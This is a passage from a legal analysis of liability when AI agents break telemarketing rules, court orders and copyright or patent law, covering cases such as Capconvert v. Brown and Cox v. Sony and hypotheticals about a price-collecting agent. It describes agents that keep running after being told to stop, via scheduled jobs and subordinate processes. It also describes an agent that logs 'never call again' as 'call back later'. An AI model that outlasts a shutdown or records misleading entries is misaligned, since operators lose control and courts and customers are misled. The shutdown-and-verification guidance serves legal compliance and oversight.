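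| What the plaintiff must prove | Would the broker face triple damages? |
|---|---|
| The broker meant to place the calls | Probably, since it set the agent to make sales calls |
| The broker knew it lacked consent (majority rule) | Only if a court treats what the customer told the agent as the broker's knowledge, or an employee found out |
| The broker knew, or was reckless in not knowing, that it lacked consent | Depends on whether it ignored an obvious risk that the agent was mishandling opt-outs |
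| The broker knew the calls broke the law | Unlikely, unless an employee knew about the request and the law |

*Wakefield v. ViSalus, Inc* (Simon, 2019) shows how much discretion judges have. A jury found that ViSalus, a marketing company, had made about 1.85 million unlawful calls, which came to $925,220,000 in damages at the minimum rate. Judge Michael Simon held that a willful caller must know that it is making telemarketing calls to cell phones or home lines, that the voice is artificial or prerecorded, and that the recipient has not given written consent, but need not know that this is illegal. He then declined to increase the damages and did not decide whether ViSalus had been willful. He reasoned that nobody appeared to have sued the company under the Act before, that it had stopped the calls soon after the lawsuit began, and that $925 million was enough of a deterrent. The Ninth Circuit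 later vacated that award on due-process grounds.

Two people in the ViSalus case had complained that the company kept calling after they asked it to stop. Simon thought that two complaints among 1.8 million calls might not have alerted the company to a serious legal problem. This reasoning makes sense for the calling program as a whole, but less sense for calls to those two people, who had each specifically warned the company about their own number.

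### What counts as an opt-out, and how long a company has

Since April 11, 2025, callers have had to process opt-out requests within a reasonable time of no more than 10 business days, according to the National Law Review. If three of the broker's 12 calls had come within the time allowed, only nine would count, and the range would fall to between $4,500 and $13,500. In November 2026 the defense lawyer Eric Troutman reported that the 10-day rule had protected Hilton in a class action. The limit makes sense for a company that sends its opt-outs to a vendor once a week, but it is longer than necessary for one whose agent could update the list during the call.

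The wording of a request to stop can matter too. Steptoe's *Court Recommends That a TCPA Defendant Consider Filing a Rule 11 Motion* describes a California case from May 2026 in which a man replied "Don't text me anymore" instead of "STOP". The company argued that an "idiosyncratic sentence" was not a reasonable way to opt out when it had offered a simple keyword. TCPAWorld's *MASSIVE WIN!* (2026) reports that in August a New York federal court found a free-form request insufficient in another case.

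One argument for keywords is that simple software can't process anything else. A company whose agent holds conversations in ordinary English would have trouble making that argument. It could still say that its instructions were clear and the customer ignored them.

In 2026 courts also disagreed about whether the Act's do-not-call rules cover text messages. A person can sue under those rules after receiving more than one "telephone call" that violates them. On July 14 the Seventh Circuit held in *Steidinger v. Blackstone Medical Services* that a text is not a telephone call, because in 1991 a telephone was a device for transmitting sound. *Best Practices in Today's Fast-Changing TCPA Environment*, from the consumer-law group NCLC, criticizes the distinction and notes that five other federal appeals courts treat texts as "calls" under a different part of the Act. That part covers artificial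 voices and certain automatic dialing equipment, so it applies to few texts. The FCC has long said that the do-not-call rules apply to texts, but since a 2025 Supreme Court decision judges no longer have to follow its interpretations.

According to WilmerHale's *Seventh Circuit Rules that Text Messages are not Telephone Calls* (2026), *Steidinger* binds federal courts only in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. It does not affect state telemarketing laws. Backman and Taub's *E.D. Pa. Confirms Text Messages Are “Telephone Calls”* (2026) reports that a federal court in Pennsylvania had held the opposite a month earlier, that text messages are telephone calls. An AI agent that keeps texting people on the do-not-call registry could therefore cost its operator $500 a message in Philadelphia and nothing under the same provision in Chicago. This dispute doesn't affect the debt-collection claim in *Chamberlain*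 or claims about artificial voices on ordinary calls.

### Lawsuits over AI callers

No court appears to have decided yet whether an AI voice agent's calls after an opt-out were willful or knowing, though there are many recent complaints. Richards (2026), in *Credit One called noncustomers with a prerecorded AI voice*, describes a suit filed on November 9, 2026, which alleges that Credit One Bank used a recording or AI voice and kept calling people after they asked it to stop. Levine (2026), in *Allstate Sued Over AI-Voice Insurance Sales Calls*, describes two suits from the same month over calls selling Allstate insurance. These are allegations, and companies often settle before a judge rules on their state of mind. Troutman reported that Altrua HealthShare agreed to pay $1.1 million over AI voice calls to 900 people, or about $1,200 per person before fees.

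Some defendants will argue that somebody else made the calls. In June 2026 an appeals court held that Allstate was not liable for a subcontractor's telemarketing calls, which a chain of contractors separated from the insurer (Santiago, *Appeals court rules Allstate not liable for subcontractor's telemarketing calls*, 2026). A company that runs the voice agent itself has no contractors between it and the calls.

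A company could also try to avoid the artificial-voice rule by changing how its calls begin. In January 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that the rule applies only when a call starts with a prerecorded message (Backman and Taub, 2026, *“You Had Me at Hello”–Not at Playback*). An AI agent that speaks as soon as the customer answers seems to be covered. It is less clear whether the rule covers a call in which a human says hello and then transfers the customer to the agent.

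### From a fixed program to an AI agent

Someone chose the three-letter comparison in *Campion*, just as someone chose the fallback price in *Quoine*, and a test with "Mike" and "Michael" would have exposed the problem. An AI agent might honor 500 opt-outs as instructed and then call the next customer who asked it to stop. Its operator would argue that the call was not deliberate, since the agent had been told not to make it.

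The comparison with a clerk makes that argument difficult. Clerks also depart from their instructions, and *Campion* puts that risk on the employer. An AI agent is more like the clerk in this respect than the three-letter program was. The Wyoming and South Carolina decisions also suggest that bankruptcy courts don't require a human decision behind each letter.

The precedent is weaker if the agent takes on a different kind of task from the one it was given. Associated Credit admitted that it meant to take money from wages, and a broker that sets an agent to make sales calls intends those calls. But suppose a landlord uses an agent only to schedule repairs. The agent finds unpaid rent in the file of a tenant the landlord knows is bankrupt, and writes to demand payment. The landlord had not meant to collect the debt. A court could reasonably find that this letter was not willful but that a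 second one was, if the landlord had learned of the first and left the agent running unchanged.

*Campion* also doesn't settle what a company knows when only its software has received a warning. Associated Credit had acted on the bankruptcy notice by submitting a claim, so the judges could say that it once knew and later forgot. That reasoning doesn't apply if a customer tells a voice agent to stop calling and no employee ever hears the recording. The mailbox argument fits this customer better than the retailer, because telemarketing calls with an artificial voice must offer a way to opt out, as JD Supra's *FCC Rules AI-Generated Voices Fall Under TCPA Restrictions* explains. But the majority rule on triple damages still requires knowledge.

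An agent can also create a misleading record. If a customer says "never call again" and the agent enters "call back later", an employee who checks the list will find nothing wrong. The broker still owes $500 for each later call, but it has a good defense to triple damages until recordings or complaints reveal the problem. This defense weakens as warnings accumulate. Troutman describes a case in which a business lender that had allegedly ignored 58 opt-out requests lost every argument it raised.

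Another reason not to extend *Campion* too far is that "willful" can require more elsewhere, even within the Bankruptcy Code. In 1998 the Supreme Court interpreted the section that prevents debtors from escaping debts for "willful" injuries, and held that the debtor must have intended the injury itself, not just the act that caused it. Klein distinguished that decision because the stay provision refers to a willful violation, not a willful injury. A creditor that violates the stay by mistake usually pays for the harm and the legal fees, and it could have prevented both by blocking the account. A low threshold for willfulness is therefore fairly easy to defend in bankruptcy, but much harder to defend where a finding of willfulness can triple the damages or lead to prison.

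## When an agent breaks a court order

A company can be in civil contempt of a court order without having acted willfully in any sense. The party seeking the contempt finding must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the order was specific and definite, and that the company knew about it and disobeyed it. That standard is between the usual civil test (more likely than not) and proof beyond a reasonable doubt. An operator whose AI agent keeps working after such an order gains little by showing that nobody chose the agent's later steps. It has to argue about what the order covered or how hard it tried to comply.

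### Disobedience without intent

The leading case on intent arose from a 1943 federal court order requiring the Jacksonville Paper Company to obey the minimum-wage, overtime and record-keeping provisions of the Fair Labor Standards Act. Three years later, the official who enforced the Act complained that the company was still underpaying employees. For example, it had given them a raise but called it a bonus and left it out when calculating overtime. The lower courts found no contempt, because the order did not mention these schemes and the company had not disobeyed willfully.

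The Supreme Court reversed in *McComb v. Jacksonville Paper Co* (1949). Justice Douglas explained that a lack of willfulness is no defense to civil contempt, because civil contempt exists to enforce an order or to compensate for losses caused by disobedience. The company had taken "a calculated risk" by looking for ways around the Act while under threat of contempt, and the trial court could make it pay the missing wages. Justice Frankfurter dissented, arguing that courts should demand strict obedience only when their orders are precise. His objection also applies to orders about software, since a ban on "using" something may leave a party unsure whether it covers a program running by itself.

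*Taggart v. Lorenzen* (2019) gave some weight to such doubts. According to Willamette Law Online's *Taggart v. Lorenzen, Executor of the Estate Of Brown* (2019), Taggart was facing a lawsuit over a business agreement when he filed for bankruptcy and obtained a discharge order, which frees a debtor from earlier debts. The state court then ruled against him and awarded the other side its lawyers' fees. The bankruptcy court held his former partners in contempt for pursuing the fees because they knew of the discharge and intended the acts that violated it, which was essentially the test in *Campion*. The Ninth Circuit vacated the contempt finding, reasoning that a sincere belief in one's right to collect prevents such a finding, even if the belief is unreasonable.

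The Supreme Court unanimously rejected both tests, as Wiggin and Dana's *Supreme Court Update* explains. A court may hold a creditor in civil contempt if there is no "fair ground of doubt", meaning no objectively reasonable basis for thinking the order allowed the conduct. The Court did not decide whether the word "willful" in the automatic-stay statute supports a stricter test, so its decision left *Campion* in place.

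A fair ground of doubt concerns what the order forbids. For example, an operator might reasonably doubt whether a ban on "scraping" applies to an agent that looks up one price for one customer. An operator that wrongly believes its agent has stopped knows that the order forbids the activity and is mistaken only about the software, so it has no such doubt. Its mistake is relevant instead to whether it took all reasonable steps within its power to comply.

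A court may also excuse small failures to comply. In *Valjakka v. Netflix*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that substantial compliance is a defense to contempt, which requires more than a few technical violations. A court would probably excuse an agent's fetching two more pages while an engineer was shutting it down, but probably not its running for three more nights.

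Criminal contempt punishes past disobedience and requires proof of willfulness beyond a reasonable doubt. In *Cheff v. Schnackenberg* (on FindLaw), officers of the Holland Furnace Company were charged with "knowingly, wilfully and intentionally" causing the company to disobey an order, and one of them, Cheff, received six months in jail. The same conduct can be both civil and criminal contempt. After a miners' strike in 1946, a judge found the mineworkers' union and its leader, John L. Lewis, guilty of both and fined the union $3.5 million and Lewis $10,000, according to the Supreme Court's opinion on FindLaw.

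A civil penalty, by contrast, usually stops when the person obeys. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Order Lifting Stay on Sanctions Order* concerns Joseph Oltmann, a witness who owed $1,000 a day until he answered certain questions under oath.

### The order against Brown's agents

*Capconvert v. Brown* applied these rules to AI agents. Capconvert, a search-marketing agency, accused Benjamin Brown of secretly building a competitor called Signyl while still on its staff. Soon after suing, it obtained a temporary restraining order, a short-term ban that lasts until the court can consider a longer one. According to Faegre Drinker, the order barred Brown and Signyl from "interacting with, using, disclosing, or making available" any Capconvert information. The ban also covered any bots or AI agents developed, trained or prompted using that information or with reference to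 it.

The second part is much broader than the first. An agent that had once received a prompt about a Capconvert client was off limits, even if it no longer had access to any of the agency's files. On May 26, 2026, the court followed the restraining order with a preliminary injunction. Signyl had no clients, and the judge asked how much business an injunction would shut down, according to *a bot maybe accessed a former employer's trade secrets*. A court might hesitate to issue such a broad ban against a company with thousands of customers who depend on its agents.

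Capconvert then asked the court to order Brown and Signyl to explain why they were not in contempt. Its expert stated that the AI assistants used to develop Signyl's models still had access to Capconvert's information after the restraining order. Brown admitted that the agents had continued to use the information. In his defense, he said he had typed "Stop working" and "DISABLE ALL CRONS". He also said the background process left only "stop-work and residual self-audit artifacts", which he did not consider his own use of the material.

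On July 28, a magistrate judge rejected Brown's distinction between his own actions and the agent's because the order expressly covered bots. The judge wrote that the distinction "rings hollow". Brown had a duty not to use any agent that had previously used Capconvert's data, and he had used one anyway.

Brown also argued that he was "merely a lay person". The judge replied that nothing in the record suggested Brown had asked a technical expert whether his way of complying would work. The judge also saw a problem with Brown making a technical argument about compliance while admitting that he lacked technical expertise.

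The judge found that Brown and Signyl had violated the restraining order. The judge also issued an order to show cause, which required them to explain why they should not be held in contempt for resisting a forensic examination of one of Brown's devices, which the restraining order had required. Such an order comes before any contempt judgment. Under a federal statute, a magistrate judge usually certifies the facts to a district judge, who decides whether they amount to contempt. Faegre Drinker's account, dated August 5, mentions no contempt judgment or penalty.

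Courts often leave this gap between finding a violation and punishing it. Another California federal court found that the hotel franchisor G6, in a dispute with a franchisee, had disobeyed a restraining order by failing to release $406,958 in booking proceeds. Lathrop GPM's *California Federal Court Orders Hospitality Franchisor to Show Cause Regarding Civil Contempt* reports that the judge gave G6 the choice of explaining itself or paying within 48 hours. The judge also disregarded transcripts from Otter.ai, an automatic transcription service, because neither side seemed to understand how it worked. Like the ruling against Brown, this suggests that judges have limited patience for people who rely on software they can't explain.

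Faegre Drinker concludes from *Capconvert* that courts may treat an agent's continuing activity as the party's own, whatever the party told the agent. This is probably right, but the case was easy because the order named bots and Brown admitted that his agents had kept using the data. If the order had only forbidden him to "use Capconvert's information," he would have had a stronger argument, though a court that regards an agent as its operator's tool would probably have reached the same result.

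If the order barred Brown from "interacting with" the agents, typing "Stop working" was itself an interaction. No sensible judge would punish someone for that, but asking an agent to check its own files for forbidden material is harder to excuse. Brown's phrase "self-audit" suggests something like this may have happened. A person under an order not to use an agent should shut it down from outside and have somebody else check the files.

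The now-vacated injunction against Perplexity also named AI agents. According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law by Accessing* (2026), it specified a destination, Amazon's protected systems, whereas the *Capconvert* order banned the agents themselves. An order limited to one destination is easier to obey because a company can block that destination and keep using its software for everything else.

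### The computer that a judge fined

Judges have not always held owners responsible for what their computers did. John and Margaret Vivian received a bankruptcy discharge in 1992, and NationsBank then sent them a letter demanding payment of a discharged debt. When the court ordered the bank to explain, it flew a senior executive from North Carolina to Miami to testify that the letter was a mistake. The judge accepted this explanation, and the bank apologized and, in his words, chastised its computer.

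A month later the computer produced another document, which showed no balance or due date but still explained how to pay. The judge suggested that the bank's lawyer assure the couple that it would not happen again, but it did a month later. The judge then held the computer in civil contempt and fined it 50 megabytes of hard-drive memory and 10 megabytes of random access memory (*In re Vivian*, Cristol 1992). The computer could purge the contempt by no longer sending the Vivians mail.

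The order is a joke, but it shows a real difficulty. Cristol had found that no human at the bank intended the letters, and seems to have thought that this left only the computer to blame. A computer owns nothing and can't respond to a threat, so the order gave the bank no new reason to fix the problem and the Vivians no money.

Under *McComb*, decided 43 years earlier, civil contempt does not require intent, so Cristol could have avoided this difficulty by asking whether the bank had taken reasonable steps to stop its computer. The bank's efforts after the first letter might have passed that test, but by the third mailing it knew that its earlier fix had failed, and it apparently had not checked the new one. NationsBank's best defense today would be that statements showing nothing owed are not attempts to collect, which might give it a fair ground of doubt under *Taggart*.

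The gap remains in criminal contempt. If no person willfully disobeyed the order, the court has nobody to convict, no matter how often the software broke it.

### What would satisfy a court

*Capconvert* shows that a typed instruction to stop may not be enough, even when it mentions scheduled jobs. It relies on the agent to shut itself down, but the agent may not control everything that is running, or may have lost track of some of it. The table lists stronger measures and what can survive each one.

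| Step | What it ends | What can survive |
|---|---|---|
| Typing "stop" | The current task, if the model acts on the instruction | Background processes, scheduled jobs, subordinate agents |
| Killing the running processes | Activity on that machine | Jobs that restart the agent, copies on other machines |
| Disabling scheduled jobs and automatic restarts | Future sessions | Processes already running, schedules kept by an outside service |
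| Revoking passwords, access keys and login sessions | Entry to protected systems | Work on data already copied, visits to public pages |
| Removing copied data from the agent's reach | Further use of those copies | Models already trained on the data |

For a trade-secret order, revoking credentials is probably the best first step, because it cuts off even a process that everyone has forgotten. It doesn't stop an agent that reads public web pages without logging in. The operator of such an agent could block the retailer's addresses on its own network, which stops the visits without finding every copy of the agent.

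The operator then has to verify that the agent has stopped. Someone should watch the traffic for longer than the longest interval between scheduled jobs, since a weekly job can show no activity for six days. The law firm Quinn Emanuel warns that some of the best evidence in AI trade-secret cases may be held by the AI platform, which may delete it. An operator should therefore ask for those records early.

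Stopping an agent can also destroy evidence. Someone who deletes a scheduled job and wipes the agent's files may comply with one part of an order and violate another, especially if the order requires a forensic examination. Disabling the job and keeping a copy is safer. In xAI's case against a former employee, Xuechen Li, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order and Permitting Expedited Discovery* dealt with both problems by providing for a forensic examination and the surrender of control and access. Giving up control of an account prevents a person from leaving something running in it by mistake.

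Courts also want proof from someone who can explain it, and they respond poorly to vague or changing accounts. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Central District of California complained that a man named Baker had treated its demands for sworn information as "little more than creative writing assignments".

*Capconvert* does not necessarily require an outside consultant. The judge objected to Brown making a technical argument without technical knowledge, so a statement from the operator's own engineer might be enough if the engineer had examined the processes, schedules and traffic. Hiring an expert could be a heavy burden for someone who runs an agent at home, but that person can often switch off the computer, which costs nothing and is easy to describe to a judge. If the agent runs on a cloud service, they can suspend the account instead.

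### Whether the order binds the developer

If the operator can't or won't stop its AI agent but the developer could cut it off in minutes, Rule 65(d) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure determines whether an injunction against the operator also binds the developer. An injunction binds only the parties, their officers, agents, servants, employees and attorneys, and anyone else "in active concert or participation" with them, and only if they have received actual notice of the order.

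As in agency law, "agents" in that list does not mean software. When the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) blocked a presidential directive to stop using Anthropic's technology, its order addressed the defendants' agents, officers and employees and "all other persons" acting for or with them. To restrict an AI agent, a court has to regulate how a party uses it, as the *Capconvert* order did.

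Most developers are not their customers' agents in the legal sense either, so the question is usually whether a developer is in active concert with the operator. A company can be in active concert even if it was never a defendant. In a *Memorandum Opinion* of March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Virginia held Libre Immigration Services in civil contempt, along with several defendants in a consumer-protection case, over its purchase of two defendants' assets.

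Doing nothing is usually not enough to make a third party subject to a court order against someone else. In *Blockowicz v. Williams* (2010), people who had written defamatory posts on a complaints website were under an injunction to remove them. The federal appeals court in Chicago refused to enforce the injunction against the website's operator, who had left the posts online but had done nothing to help the writers disobey.

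A developer that runs the model on its own servers is more involved than a website that leaves a post online, because the developer's computers produce each new step the agent takes. If the retailer sent the developer a copy of the order and identified the operator's account, and the developer kept serving that account, a court could reasonably call this participation. The developer would reply that it sells the same service to everyone and can't tell which requests involve the retailer. That reply is convincing if the retailer sent only the order, but much weaker if the retailer also identified an account that the developer could suspend.

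A plaintiff can avoid the problem by suing the developer. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI in a California state court, saying her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her. Judge Harold Kahn ordered the company to keep the man's account locked until a hearing on May 6, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). Because OpenAI was a defendant, the plaintiff didn't have to show that it was acting in concert with its user. But this approach requires a plausible legal claim against the developer, which a retailer that objects to one operator's agent may not have.

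### Days 2 to 5 under a court order

The operator of the price-collecting agent could not be in contempt for ignoring the retailer's letter, because the letter was not a court order. Suppose instead that on day 0 the operator received an injunction forbidding it to collect the retailer's prices by any means, including AI agents, and that a company lawyer read the injunction that day.

The engineer's "stop" on day 2 ended one session, but the nightly job started others until day 5. The operator has no fair ground of doubt, since the order plainly covered what the agent was doing. It also can't easily claim that it took all reasonable steps, because its lawyer apparently told nobody about the order and nobody looked for a job that would restart the agent. Brown at least told his agent to disable its scheduled jobs. A court is therefore likely to find the operator in civil contempt for days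 2 to 5, even if the engineer sincerely believed that the agent had stopped.

The penalty might be modest. A daily fine would have nothing to compel after day 5, because the collecting has ended. The retailer could ask for compensation for its losses and for the cost of proving the violation, which may be larger than the losses.

Criminal contempt would be much harder to prove, because the engineer did not know about the order and the lawyer may not have known the agent was still running. If the engineer had read the injunction, remembered the nightly job and left it in place, a prosecutor could point to one person who knew the order forbade the collecting and chose to let it continue.

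## Willful infringement of copyrights and patents

Direct infringement of a patent or copyright requires no guilty state of mind, so a company can be liable for its own infringing acts even if it meant no harm. Willfulness mostly affects the size of the award. An operator's defense that nobody knew what its agent was copying therefore bears mainly on how much it owes, not on whether it is liable.

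In secondary liability claims, the defendant's state of mind can still determine whether it is liable at all. In March 2026 the Supreme Court made these claims much harder to win.

### What a copied work costs

A copyright owner can claim its actual losses and the infringer's profits, or choose statutory damages, which require no proof of loss. Statutory damages range from $750 to $30,000 for each work, and can reach $150,000 if the infringement was willful, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026). A court may award as little as $200 if the infringer proves that it did not know it was infringing and had no reason to think so. An owner who registered the copyright only after the copying began usually can't claim statutory damages.

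Copying is willful if the infringer knew that it was infringing or recklessly disregarded the owner's rights. An infringer can be reckless even if no one warned it. In *Unicolors v. Urban Outfitters* (2017), the Ninth Circuit upheld a finding of willfulness against a clothing company that had made no attempt to check whether anyone owned the fabric design it used.

A mistaken belief can also defeat willfulness if it was reasonable enough. In *Princeton University Press v. Michigan Document Services* (1996), a copy shop sold photocopied course readings without paying the publishers because its owner believed the copying was fair use. The federal appeals court in Cincinnati held that the copying was not fair use, but that the owner's belief was not so unreasonable as to make the infringement willful.

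The price-collecting agent probably infringes no copyright if it takes only prices, because copyright does not protect facts. Suppose it also saves the retailer's product photographs, all of which are registered. It has copied 10 when the retailer's letter arrives. The letter lists those 10 and objects to any copying of photographs from the site. A company lawyer reads the letter and does nothing, and the agent copies 30 more photographs.

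| What the court finds | First 10 works | Next 30 works | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the copying was willful | $7,500 to $300,000 | $22,500 to $900,000 | $30,000 to $1.2 million |
| The copying was willful after the letter | $7,500 to $300,000 | $22,500 to $4.5 million | $30,000 to $4.8 million |
| All of the copying was willful | $7,500 to $1.5 million | $22,500 to $4.5 million | $30,000 to $6 million |

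Willfulness raises the maximum award but not the minimum, so a judge or jury that thought the harm trivial could award $30,000 on any of these findings. The second finding is the most likely here. A court might reach the third if the operator had sent its agent to collect pictures without any check on who owned them, much as Urban Outfitters did with its fabric.

If nobody had opened the letter, the retailer would have to argue that the operator was reckless. It could point out that the operator let software copy pictures from other companies' websites while nobody read the legal mailbox. That argument is reasonable, but weaker than one supported by a lawyer's notes in the margin of the letter, which would show that the lawyer had read it.

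Statutory damages depend on the number of works copied, not the number of copies. An agent that saves one photograph 500 times exposes its operator to one award. If the agent copied one of the first 10 photographs again after the letter, the retailer would still get a single award for that photograph but could argue for the higher maximum. The parts of a compilation also count as one work, so the operator might argue that the retailer published all 40 photographs as a single catalog. Courts disagree about when that argument succeeds. It could save a great deal of money for an operator whose agent can collect thousands of different pictures in a night.

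### When an agent uses a patented method

A patent infringer owes at least a reasonable royalty, roughly what a willing customer would have paid for a license. A judge may as much as triple the damages. In *Halo Electronics v. Pulse Electronics* (2016), the Supreme Court explained when a judge should do so.

Halo held patents on packages for transformers that sit on circuit boards. In 2002 it wrote to Pulse twice to offer a license. A Pulse engineer concluded that the patents were invalid, and Pulse kept selling its products. A jury later found that Pulse had infringed and had very probably done so willfully. The lower courts still refused to increase the damages, because Pulse's lawyers had presented a reasonable defense at trial.

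The Supreme Court rejected that approach. It held that subjective willfulness (intentional or knowing infringement) can justify higher damages, and that courts must judge it by what the infringer knew at the time. A defense that lawyers think of years later doesn't help, unlike in *Safeco*, where an objectively reasonable reading of the statute was enough. The Court added that judges should generally reserve increased damages for egregious behavior and may refuse them even after a finding of willfulness. In *Bayer v. Baxalta* (2021), the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, held that knowing about a patent and infringing it is not enough to show willfulness, because the infringement must be deliberate or intentional.

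Suppose a delivery company uses an agent to plan its routes every night. The agent finds, by trial and error, a way of grouping parcels that a competitor has patented, and nobody at the company notices. Independent discovery is a defense to copyright infringement but generally not to patent infringement, so the company owes a royalty from the first night. The competitor then sends a letter that gives the patent number and compares each step of the method with the company's routes. The agent keeps grouping parcels the same way.

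Whether the company infringed willfully depends on what its employees did with the letter. If an engineer compared the patent with the agent's logs, concluded that the agent skipped a required step and wrote down why, the company probably did not infringe willfully, even if the engineer was wrong. If the engineer agreed with the competitor and a manager kept the agent running because a replacement would be expensive, willfulness is easy to prove. If nobody read the letter, the competitor would struggle to show that the infringement was deliberate. The company could still be at risk, however, because some Federal Circuit decisions since *Halo* have described willfulness as including cases where the risk of infringement was so obvious that the company should have known of it.

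The case is harder when somebody reads the letter but nobody finds out what the agent does. If the agent plans routes differently each night, the company may truthfully say it doesn't know which method the agent used on a particular night. That ignorance alone isn't willful blindness, which under *Global-Tech v. SEB* requires both a belief that infringement is highly probable and deliberate action to avoid confirming it. A company lawyer who thought the competitor was almost certainly right, and told the engineers to stop logging how the agent grouped parcels, would meet both requirements. A general policy of not reading patents is harder to classify.

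*Global-Tech* concerned induced infringement, in which one company encourages another to infringe, so it applies most directly to the agent's developer. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, a guest post on Goldman's blog, emphasizes that inducement requires knowledge that the encouraged acts infringe, or willful blindness to it, and that recklessness and negligence are not enough. A developer that received the competitor's letter and then published a guide to setting up the agent for this method would face a serious risk of liability for inducement. In *Commil v. Cisco* (2015), the Supreme Court held that believing a patent is invalid is no defense to inducement, although believing that the customers do not infringe can be.

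If a reasonable royalty in the delivery company's case were $200,000 for the period before the letter and $300,000 for the period after it, the company would owe $500,000 if it did not infringe willfully. If its infringement after the letter was willful and the judge trebled only the damages for that period, it would owe $1.1 million. Judges consider, among other things, whether the infringer investigated in good faith, how long it continued, whether it hid what it was doing and whether it tried to correct the problem. An engineer's failed attempt to stop the agent could therefore reduce the award even if a jury found willfulness.

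The patent statute bars a plaintiff from using an infringer's failure to get legal advice as proof of willfulness, so the competitor needs other evidence of what somebody at the company knew.

### *Cox v. Sony*

Copyright owners often sue the company that provides a service instead of the people who use it to infringe. In 2013 and 2014, Cox Communications, an internet provider, received 163,148 notices on behalf of Sony and other record companies about subscribers sharing music illegally. Ochoa describes Cox's response as a 13-strike policy that began with polite requests and ended in termination. Ochoa notes that in two years Cox cut off 32 subscribers for repeat infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills.

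A jury found Cox secondarily liable and its infringement willful. It awarded slightly less than $100,000 for each of 10,017 works, or $1 billion in total. Without the finding of willfulness, the jury could have awarded at most about $300 million. The trial judge later agreed that the jury had counted some works twice, because a song and a recording of that song support only one award.

The federal appeals court in Richmond ordered a new trial on damages but upheld the finding of contributory infringement, because Cox had knowingly continued to serve repeat infringers to keep their fees. On March 25, 2026, the Supreme Court reversed. Justice Thomas wrote for seven justices that a company is not liable for "merely providing a service to the general public" while knowing that some people will use it to infringe. The provider must intend infringement, and a copyright owner can prove that intent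 in only two ways.

One route is inducement, which requires specific acts that actively encourage infringement. The file-sharing company Grokster had done this by marketing its software to former users of Napster, a service known for music piracy. The other route is tailoring a service to infringement, so that it has no substantial lawful use. Cox had done neither, because it had discouraged infringement, however feebly, and people use internet access for many lawful purposes. *Knowledge Isn't Enough* (Crouch, 2026) points out that the two routes correspond to the patent statute's rules on helping others infringe.

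Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox was not liable but thought the majority had unnecessarily limited secondary liability. She would have kept a rule against aiding and abetting, under which a court can sometimes infer intent from knowledge that harm is substantially certain. Cox did not know enough for that, because a notice identified only an internet connection, which might serve a whole family, a university dormitory or a neighbor with the Wi-Fi password. She also warned that the majority had left internet providers little reason to follow the DMCA's safe-harbor rules.

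Her reasoning would be less favorable to the developer of an AI agent. A developer can often identify the account, the instructions and every page the agent opened, so a detailed notice could leave the developer with little doubt about who was infringing and what would happen next. But seven justices declined to treat such knowledge as sufficient for liability.

The Court had also agreed to decide whether mere knowledge of someone else's infringement makes a defendant's own infringement willful, but it did not do so. Ochoa infers that such knowledge will not be enough for a contributory infringer. That seems right, but it does not protect the operator in the photograph example, because the operator's own agent made the copies. Willful infringement ordinarily means knowing that one's own copying infringes.

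### How lower courts have applied *Cox*

After the decision, the New York Times abandoned its contributory claim against OpenAI, and a group of music publishers dropped their secondary claims against Anthropic, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *New York Times abandons contributory infringement claim v. OpenAI* (2026). The Times then tried a new theory, alleging that Microsoft had designed a computing platform specifically to train OpenAI's models. According to the same site's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026), Judge Stein refused to let the Times and the Daily News add new theories so late.

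Authors suing the chipmaker Nvidia have done better. They allege that Nvidia gave customers scripts for downloading and preparing The Pile, a dataset that included pirated books. Nvidia argued that the scripts belonged to a general platform for building AI models, which had many lawful uses. In May 2026, according to Frankfurt Kurnit, the judge considered the scripts separately from the platform and found it plausible that they had no lawful use. The same approach could matter for agents, because a general-purpose agent has lawful uses but a ready-made add-on that collects films from pirate sites might not.

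In *Grecco v. Twitter*, a case about unanswered takedown notices, the photographer Michael Grecco's company complained about 111 photographs that Twitter's users had posted. Judge Maame Ewusi-Mensah Frimpong held that Twitter might have infringed directly, because it had received the notices, controlled whether the pictures stayed up, and did nothing. *Cox* concerns contributory infringement, so it does not necessarily rule out this theory. If other courts accept the theory, a passive host could become a direct infringer by ignoring a notice.

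*Will Lower Courts Find Ways Around Cox v. Sony?* (Goldman, 2026) argues that this reasoning should not work. Goldman doubts it fits the Ninth Circuit's rules on volition and says it clearly conflicts with *Cablevision*. He also finds the judge's attempt to distinguish *Cox* unpersuasive, since Cox had received many notices too, and he suspects she had written most of the opinion before the Supreme Court ruled. In June 2026, another California federal court rejected a similar argument in *Art Records v. YouTube*, even though YouTube had allegedly considered and refused the takedown requests.

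Goldman has the stronger argument. A company can learn from a notice what is on its computers, but the notice does not change who put it there. The *Grecco* ruling also came at an early stage, when the judge had to assume the allegations were true. She held that 38 of the 111 claims were too late.

*Cox* did not change vicarious liability for copyright infringement, which does not require knowledge. The copyright owner must show that the defendant could supervise the infringer and profited directly from the infringement. Cox had defeated this claim in the appeals court because its subscribers paid a flat monthly fee whatever they did online. Many AI developers charge by usage, so an agent that copies 10,000 photographs earns its developer more than one that copies 10. Such a developer could not rely on Cox's flat-fee argument, though a court might still treat the extra revenue as payment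 for computing rather than for infringement.

### Is a developer more like an internet provider or a direct infringer?

In *Justices reject billion-dollar judgment for copyright infringement by internet service provider*, Mann expects defendants to use *Cox* in disputes about AI systems that go astray without anyone having "intentionally" designed them to. A developer could argue that, like Cox, it sells a general service to the public, knows that some customers will infringe and does not encourage them. It could also argue that it should be able to ignore a single notice if Cox could ignore most of the 163,148 it received.

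Two differences weaken the comparison between Cox and an agent's developer. Cox carried files that its subscribers had chosen, but an agent may choose the files itself while running on the developer's servers. A developer could also often block one website or one kind of task and leave the customer with everything else, while Cox's main sanction was to cut off a whole household. Under *Cox*, though, a company is not contributorily liable merely because it could have prevented infringement and did not. These differences help a copyright owner mainly if they persuade a court that the developer made the copies or is vicariously liable.

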